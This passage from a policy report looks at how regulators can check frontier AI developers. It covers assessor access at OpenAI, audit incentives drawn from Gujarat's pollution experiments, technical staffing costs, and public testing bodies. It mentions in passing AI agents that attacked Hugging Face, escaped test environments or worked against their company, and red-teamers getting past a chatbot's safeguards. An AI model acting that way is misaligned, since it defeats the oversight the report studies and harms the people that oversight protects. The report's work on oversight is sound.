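The assessors can see some unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. OpenAI says this lets them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", which is probably true (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Apollo is asking whether the safeguards would detect a model working against the company, which is close to what regulators wanted to know after July.

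But none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises, so an agency can't expect these reports to show whether the company followed its Preparedness Framework.

Employees who want to raise a problem also face obstacles. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the station that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

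Shortly before the announcement, OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the investigators' technical contact. Whether or not OpenAI had good grounds, engineers who saw this may be more careful about what they tell assessors.

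OpenAI can redact confidential information from the reports, though for Apollo's it has agreed not to ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. In its announcement, it also kept the right to ask assessors to delay publication. A delay can be justified while a security flaw remains unfixed, but it can also mean that a finding comes out after an agency's deadline for a decision. The agency should ask for the draft when the assessor delivers it to the company.

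One clause in Apollo's agreement could help investigators. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. An agency could then investigate what OpenAI declined to confirm. For example, a state lawyer could subpoena OpenAI about it and require a sworn answer.

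### Illinois's annual audits

These arrangements are voluntary, and either company can let them lapse. Illinois, by contrast, will require yearly audits under its SB 315 starting in 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to Morrison Foerster. Since the law otherwise resembles California's, the auditor's main task will presumably be to check whether a company followed its safety framework.

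Much of that is ordinary auditing. An accountant can look for the minutes of a risk committee or confirm that a senior executive approved a release. Auditing is harder when the framework depends on a technical judgement. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI's indirect tests were good enough to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. An audit against a company's own framework also does little to show whether the framework is any good, because a developer could pass every year by promising very little.

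People disagree about whether enough qualified auditors will exist by 2028. The organisations with the best record are small. METR has six people inside Anthropic and also works at OpenAI, and its policy of refusing payment is hard to reconcile with a commercial audit. Some specialists also own shares in developers or sell them other services. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. This is right, but it shrinks the pool further. Reuters' sources described a measure that would shrink it again by preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, so five developers would need five qualified teams at once.

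Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That money could train many auditors before 2028, but the plan also suggests that the two companies don't think the capacity exists today. Illinois will probably find enough firms that can check procedures but too few that can challenge a developer's safety tests.

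The same money creates a conflict of interest, which Anthropic admits. When it announced the deal, the company said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Good experimental evidence supports this view.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Until about 2009, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that removed this incentive.

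They worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator and 473 factories for two years. About half the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the readings (a "back-check").
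4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had independent teams measure pollution in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors joining.

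The factories also polluted less, which is the more important result for a regulator. Emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. The experiment did not change the pollution limits or the penalties, so factories apparently cleaned up because they expected the regulator to learn their true readings and act on them.

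The main limitation is that the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool or the back-checks.

### What carries over to a handful of developers

The conflict of interest is probably worse in AI because auditors have fewer possible clients. An auditor in Gujarat had hundreds and still skewed its readings to keep one. If five developers buy audits, each is a fifth of the market, so an auditor that angers one loses far more business, and the other four will hear about it.

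A central pool, in which developers pay a levy and the state pays the auditors, would work with five companies as well as with 500. A lottery also works with few companies, because its main purpose is to stop them from choosing a friendly auditor. But it requires several auditors who are good enough for any of the companies, which Gujarat had and Illinois may not. The auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure soot but lacked a reason to report it honestly. A lottery among AI auditors could assign a developer to an honest firm that doesn't understand the developer's tests.

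Back-checks need more adaptation. A technician can put a probe in a chimney and compare two numbers, whereas two teams that test the same AI safeguard may differ because one tried harder attacks. The second team should therefore first repeat the first team's exact test, and only then try its own. With so few developers there are also few audits to sample, so it makes sense to sample individual claims within an audit. Suppose an agency has a second team recheck one claim in five, chosen at random after the auditor has signed. If ten of the auditor's claims are false, the chance that the recheck covers at least one of them is about

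1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

With three false claims, the chance of detection falls to about 49%. That may still be enough to make an auditor careful if being caught means losing all future work from the pool.

The Gujarat design does not give auditors access. The factories were legally required to let auditors in, and chimneys are hard to hide. METR had no such right at OpenAI and needed the company's continued cooperation. A different payment arrangement would not have changed that, because METR wasn't taking OpenAI's money. For AI, a law that lets auditors choose which records to see may well matter more than a neutral source of funds.

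### Public or private auditors

Governments could also do the testing themselves. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors with deep access to a developer's confidential information, partly because this approach wouldn't depend on expertise that governments mostly lack. But Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), who studied nine audit regimes in other industries, argue in *Public vs Private Bodies* that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Their reasons are that the risks are high, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify.

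The two proposals overlap more than this suggests. Stein and colleagues would have private firms, under public oversight, audit governance and security and run tests that need only a model's ordinary inputs and outputs. The proposals still differ on who should do the deepest tests. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees for auditing, as in nuclear safety, and no agency that questions AI developers has close to that many.

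In 2026, private researchers were inside OpenAI eight days after it disclosed the break-in, and no government produced anything comparable. But OpenAI set the terms of their access, and they couldn't examine the safeguards. The AI Office can force a company to give access to its models, which no private auditor can do. Since private auditors lack authority and public agencies lack staff, the best arrangement for the next few years is probably for private specialists to run the tests under public powers. The agency would choose the team, define the scope, pay it from a pooled fund and receive the full report before the developer can redact anything.

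The Boeing case shows how relying on outside experts could fail. The FAA also relied on private engineers acting under public authority, and it had too few staff to notice what the engineers were not passing on. Those engineers worked for Boeing, which is a large difference, but an agency that only forwards an auditor's conclusions would be similarly unable to notice omissions.

### Choosing an expert without having one

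An agency without specialists has to pick an expert before it can check anything, and Goldman's criteria for laypeople, such as interests and track record, are a reasonable start. Interests are easier to check than track record. The agency can ask candidates whether they hold shares in a developer, have worked for one, use its free computing credits or hope to be invited back. Almost every good candidate will have a tie like this, so the agency should find out what it is and avoid choosing two experts with the same tie.

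An evaluator's track record should include findings that a developer would not have liked. METR, for example, has rejected the evidence in one Anthropic report and said that another understated the facts. If an evaluator has agreed with the developer in all ten of its published reports, an agency has little reason to assume that every developer was careful, though that is possible.

The agency can also set a test that an official can mark with only an answer key. It could give each candidate 20 run logs, exactly five of which contain a break-in, and ask which five. Someone who guessed would get all five right once in 15,504 attempts. Preparing the logs takes a specialist, perhaps from a university or a company that has had a break-in, who should not be one of the candidates. Passing would show that a candidate can read logs, but not that they can judge a safeguard.

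When two experts disagree, the agency should first find out what they disagree about. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk from the July models was low but disagreed about whether the models had crossed a warning threshold. An official can ask each side which number it used, where it puts the threshold and which assumption accounts for the difference. Some disputes are about wording. For example, a speedup of 1.97 can accurately be described as "not yet" two or as about two, and an official without engineering training can decide which phrase would give a reader the better idea.

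If two equally reliable experts really disagree, their opinions cancel out, and consulting a third who is right three times in four still leaves the agency with a 25% chance of being wrong. It is often better to have the first two agree on an experiment whose result they predict differently, write down their predictions and let somebody else run it. The agency then only has to compare the result with the predictions.

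For some questions, no such experiment exists or can be finished in time. The agency may still be able to act without settling them. Suppose one expert believes OpenAI's new barriers would contain its next hacking test and another doubts it. The agency could ask the company to run the test on a network with no physical link to the internet, which both experts might accept even if they never agree about the barriers.

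## How can an agency build technical capacity of its own?

An agency with even a few engineers can write better questions, test some claims itself and judge the outside experts it hires. It could start with three people. One would turn legal questions into technical demands, for example by asking for run logs as data files instead of the page images that Alabama wanted from OpenAI. Another would check the logs for gaps and faked entries. The third would rerun the developer's evaluations under different conditions. The team would need access to the models. It would also need a secure computer system, because a run log can contain stolen passwords or a working method of attack.

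### What three people would cost

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, is a useful guide to the cost of technical staff because its pay is public. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. According to AISI's *Careers* page, technical staff receive a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", and the institute pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension.

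| Item | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Three salaries | £435,000 | 3 × £145,000 |
| Pensions | £63,000 | 28.97% of base salary; assumes that half of total pay is base salary |
| National Insurance (a payroll tax) | £63,000 | 15% of each salary above £5,000 |
| Computing and use of AI models | £300,000 | Assumption; METR used about $400,000 worth of model time to investigate the Hugging Face break-in |
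| Secure room, equipment and travel | £140,000 | Assumption |
| Total | About £1 million ($1.35 million) | |

The cost of computing is the least certain item. In July 2026 AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", because low-budget tests can understate what a model can do (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). If the team needed ten times as much computing, the total would rise to about £3.7 million. Salaries in New York or California would also differ from those in London.

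Three people can't cover for one another during illness or holidays. Hiring two more at the same pay would bring the total cost to about £1.4 million ($1.85 million), still less than a fifth of what New York has set aside to carry out the RAISE Act.

Frontier developers pay far more. According to The Star, many AISI employees turned down packages worth several million dollars a year. At an illustrative $2 million each, the low end of that range, three salaries would cost an agency $6 million instead of $585,000. A state office is unlikely to pay that, so it has to recruit people who will accept much less.

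### Hiring below the market rate

Governments can recruit technical staff, as AISI has done. AISI says it has more than 100 of them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with drawing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. Some of its staff describe the job as a "tour of duty".

The institute's staff are also good at testing models. The Star reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. One team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. A team like that could check a developer's claim that its filter blocks 98% of attacks.

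Other agencies could copy some of AISI's hiring methods. AISI tests applicants with coding tasks and technical interviews, and it can hire technical staff of almost any nationality. The talent allowance lets it pay engineers more than their civil service base salary. A state office could also raise pay through a special pay scale, if its legislature allowed one.

But AISI also offers its researchers early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and the freedom to publish. A state attorney general's office can currently offer none of these. Its cases are probably its best attraction, since few engineers outside the companies will ever read the logs of a real break-in.

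The United States has been less successful. Its federal testing centre is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and CAISSI has had no permanent head since. Its staff size is not public.

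In June a House of Representatives committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed raising it to $100 million and removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both amendments, conceding that nobody yet knew the right numbers.

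More money alone would not give engineers a reason to stay at an office that keeps losing its directors. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes wider cuts to the federal government's expert workforce and new rules that make some career officials easier to dismiss. These changes could give states a chance to hire experienced people.

Caputo also argues that AI tools could let courts, legislators and the public examine complicated government records much more cheaply. The same tools could help three engineers get through a developer's records. The agency would still need the engineers to notice when the tool is wrong, which sometimes took METR's researchers a while.

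### Skills that go out of date

An engineer who knew how to test chatbots in 2024 may not know how to investigate hundreds of agents that share a message board. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concludes that the country must "constantly refresh" its capabilities at the frontier of AI. Short tours of duty help because each new recruit brings recent experience, but they also make a small team fragile. If people stay for two years on average, a team of three loses someone every eight months.

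The agency can reduce the damage by writing down its methods and keeping its tests as working software. It doesn't have to write all of that software itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AI safety nonprofits around the world already use AISI's evaluation tools.

### Access that depends on goodwill

AISI has the technical staff that most enforcing agencies lack, but it cannot compel companies to disclose anything. It relies on voluntary agreements, and The Star reports that even under these it gets no information about how the leading models are trained.

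The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in September 2026, when the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* goes further, saying the Trump administration had blocked access for all foreign testing bodies. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that testing of the latest models had resumed, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

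An institute that depends on developers' goodwill also has a reason not to help enforcers, because a developer fined over the institute's results could refuse to share its next model. Britain has not faced this problem yet because it has no law on frontier AI safety to enforce. AISI already gives private findings to some government agencies, but no public rule settles whether it could pass them to a foreign enforcer such as the EU AI Office.

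The Commons committee wants a legal right of access to models, which Narayan's October plans did not include. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, told ITPro in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

A right of access would remove most of the threat, since a developer could no longer shut the testers out after an unwelcome result. But the developer might still explain less, because engineers who help a testing team today could start sending every answer through a lawyer if they expect to see it in court. For the most serious risks, an agency should accept less help from engineers, because testers offer little protection against a company that breaks the rules if they can never report it.

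CAISSI also depends on companies' cooperation, and it has drawn closer to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three senior officials would move there. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear political interference, while supporters hope for more influence and money. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, so states can't simply read its results.

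CAISI probably can't send confidential results to state attorneys general. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential information unless a law authorises it. A state attorney general would therefore probably need the developer's consent or a specific legal basis to get CAISI's private findings. It would be easier to subpoena the developer for its copy of the report.

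### New York's research centre

In November 2026, New York announced its own testing programme, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. More than 80 scientists from around the state will contribute. ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026) names the computer scientists Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University as interim directors.

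The centre's research is relevant to the events of July. Morrisett told CBS News, in *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, that it could work on mathematical methods ("formal methods") for stopping agents from escaping their test environments. But the 80 contributing scientists won't be as available as employees, since most professors also teach and write papers, and an investigator may need somebody to read a log within days. The centre should therefore employ at least a few full-time engineers for the state's cases.

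It can also study only what companies make public, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. That rules out models like the unreleased one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The RAISE Act may offer a partial solution. DIGIT can choose to share incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments with other government bodies, and must consider sharing them with the attorney general. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also allows only people authorised by the office to see the summaries. Binghamton is a state university, so DIGIT could arguably authorise some of the centre's researchers to read them. But the Act doesn't mention the centre, and a developer might object.

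DIGIT can also write new rules, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes in its comparison with California, which gave the work to existing agencies. The Act allows DIGIT to consider further reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. DIGIT could try to use this power to require a developer to hand over the relevant run logs, which would help the centre more than another 80 scientists would.

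| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | New York centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Not public | More than 80 contributing scientists |
| Money | £360 million in government funding | $10 million a year | $55 million in initial funding |
| Unreleased models | Voluntary access | Voluntary access | No special access |
| Passing findings to an enforcing agency | No British frontier AI law to enforce; rules for foreign agencies unclear | Probably needs consent or a legal basis for confidential results | Can share its tests of public models; role in confidential cases unclear |

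### Making developers pay

Under the RAISE Act, large frontier developers must pay the full cost of administering the law, including indirect costs. If the $10.4 million budget were a yearly cost and five developers split it equally, each would pay about $2.1 million, or 0.4% of the revenue of the smallest company the law counts as large. The three engineers alone would cost each developer about $270,000.

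The Act does not specify how to calculate each company's share. It also does not clearly cover the attorney general's costs, so DIGIT may be able to charge developers for engineers while the attorney general may have to ask the legislature for money to sue them.

Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which uses them to hire people to review new medicines. In return, the agency agreed to deadlines for its decisions. Every five years, the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry, and then Congress has to renew the arrangement.

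The money has helped the FDA work faster, but the deadlines may have done harm. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that medicines approved just before a deadline were later more likely to have serious safety problems than those approved at other times. The study can't show that rushing caused every such problem, but it is a good reason not to let companies bargain over how quickly an agency works.

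New York's fees are safer in this respect because developers owe them regardless of what the office finds and aren't paying for approval of a model. A developer could still lobby the legislature to cut the office's budget. Stein and colleagues recommend funding oversight with both industry fees and public money. The public share would let an office keep its engineers if the fees fell or a company challenged them in court.

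Donations give companies more influence because companies can withdraw them. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business support AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making models behave as intended, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project has £27 million in total, much less than the institute's government funding, and it pays for research rather than tests of particular companies. An enforcing agency should not take such money for its own investigations.

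New York's centre began with a $30 million gift and $25 million from the state university system (SUNY, 2026). The lead donor, Tom Secunda, co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg and chairs Empire AI, the public-private consortium that will supply the centre's computing power (EIN Presswire, *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*). Bloomberg is not a frontier developer, so Secunda is a better source of money than OpenAI would be, but the centre should still publish who pays for each project.

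Companies can also influence an agency by building its tests. In October 2026 the data company Scale published a benchmark for judging the risks of AI in chemistry, which it developed in partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Meta, which trains its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The test may be excellent, but an agency that uses it should have someone who can check whether it favours Meta's models.

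### Staff who come from developers and go back

An agency can also borrow engineers. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, US federal agencies can exchange staff with states and universities, normally for up to two years. Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to explore staff exchanges between their AI institutes. A state attorney general could borrow an engineer from a university or a federal laboratory much sooner than she could create a new pay scale.

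Borrowing staff from a developer is riskier. An engineer on leave from OpenAI would know its systems very well, but could hardly investigate the company and then return to it. If the agency investigated only Anthropic, the engineer would still learn a rival's secrets.

Permanent staff can have similar conflicts. AISI's chief technology officer used to work at OpenAI, and other senior staff came from Google DeepMind. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and in May 2026 The Star expected it to reach $900 billion soon. At that valuation, a £10,000 stake from early 2023 would be worth £2.25 million, ignoring dilution from new shares. A rule against holding such shares, like the one Anthropic supports for outside evaluators, can therefore cost a recruit a lot of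 money.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, warns of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry comes to control its regulators. Regulators who lack expertise have to turn to the industry's own experts, which gives large companies a chance to shape the rules. Dickinson concludes that governments should mostly rely on general law instead of writing new rules for each technology. But enforcing general law also takes expertise. California is suing OpenAI under such a law, and its lawyers still have to understand what the agents did.

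A more specific worry is that officials will go easy on a company where they hope to work, but the evidence is mixed. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) studied 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator. On average, those who later joined firms that defend companies had been tougher enforcers, perhaps because winning cases showed their skill. The researchers found some signs of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington.

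That is only partly reassuring, because a securities lawyer can choose among many law firms, whereas an AI engineer has only a few possible employers at the frontier and may have investigated all of them. Barring staff from joining a developer for, say, a year after investigating it would help, but a much longer ban might put off the people the agency most needs.

### Inspectors inside the companies

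The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The inspectors see problems as they arise, without waiting for the company's report. The regulator limits inspectors to seven years at one plant to keep them from growing too close to the company.

Resident inspectors could help with AI because vetting a developer's answers depends heavily on knowing which records exist. An inspector who attended a developer's safety meetings might hear about a disconnected monitor that no lawyer would have known to ask about. Unlike Boeing's designees, these inspectors would work for the public. At AISI's top salary, two inspectors at each of five developers would cost about £1.9 million a year in pay, pensions and payroll tax.

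Inspectors stationed inside a company also need somebody at headquarters who acts on what they report. The federal regulator of national banks had examiners at Wells Fargo while the bank's employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2017, the regulator reviewed its own work and found that it had known in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices and had failed to follow them up properly.

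The larger obstacle is legal. The RAISE Act does not provide for resident inspectors, and the AI Office's power to enter premises covers AI products rather than the models themselves. Until the law changes, a public inspector could work inside a developer only with the developer's consent, as METR does at Anthropic.

### Sharing one team

Most states will probably question a frontier developer only occasionally, so hiring engineers for each state makes little sense. If ten states shared the five-person team described above, each would pay about $185,000 a year, less than the cost of one engineer. The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August could start by sharing such a team.

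States that share engineers would have to agree on who decides which case comes first and whether the engineers may use one state's confidential records in another's investigation. New York's law seems to help, because it lets DIGIT send reports to "other governmental entities" and doesn't limit these to agencies in New York. Other states may have stricter rules. A joint investigation, in which each state demands the same records, would avoid much of the difficulty.

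In the EU, national authorities can call on the Scientific Panel's experts, although they may have to pay for them. This arrangement suits a country that needs a specialist for two weeks a year, but it would not suit the AI Office, which has enough work to employ its own specialists.

### What extra inspections achieved in Gujarat

Adding staff does not automatically make companies behave better. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), who also reformed pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, tested more frequent inspections there in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

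The factories that received the random visits complied only slightly more often, and average emissions hardly changed. The researchers attributed this to inspectors already visiting the factories they suspected most. They estimated that half the factories normally got less than one visit a year, while the ones that looked dirtiest might get ten. The random visits therefore found fewer extreme polluters. The researchers estimated that a visit chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as a random one.

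A new engineer at an AI agency should therefore not spend most of their time on random checks. Suppose a developer has made 200 claims, ten of which are false, and the engineer can check 20. A random selection will include one false claim on average. If tips and inconsistencies make each false claim three times as likely to be picked as each true one, the average rises to about 2.7, almost as many as three engineers would find by picking at random. A few random checks are still worth doing, because otherwise developers could work out which claims nobody examines.

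But Gujarat's inspectors could target their inspections well only because they had some idea which factories were dirty. Even so, the researchers found that the regulator's information was poor and that better monitoring would have reduced pollution. Agencies that regulate AI know much less about developers, so their first engineers should help collect better information, for example by defining what an incident report must contain or following up whistleblowers' tips.

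The experiment also compared factories that received some inspections with factories that received twice as many. An agency's first engineer probably makes a much bigger difference than a second visit to a factory that inspectors already know, because without an engineer the agency can't check a log at all.
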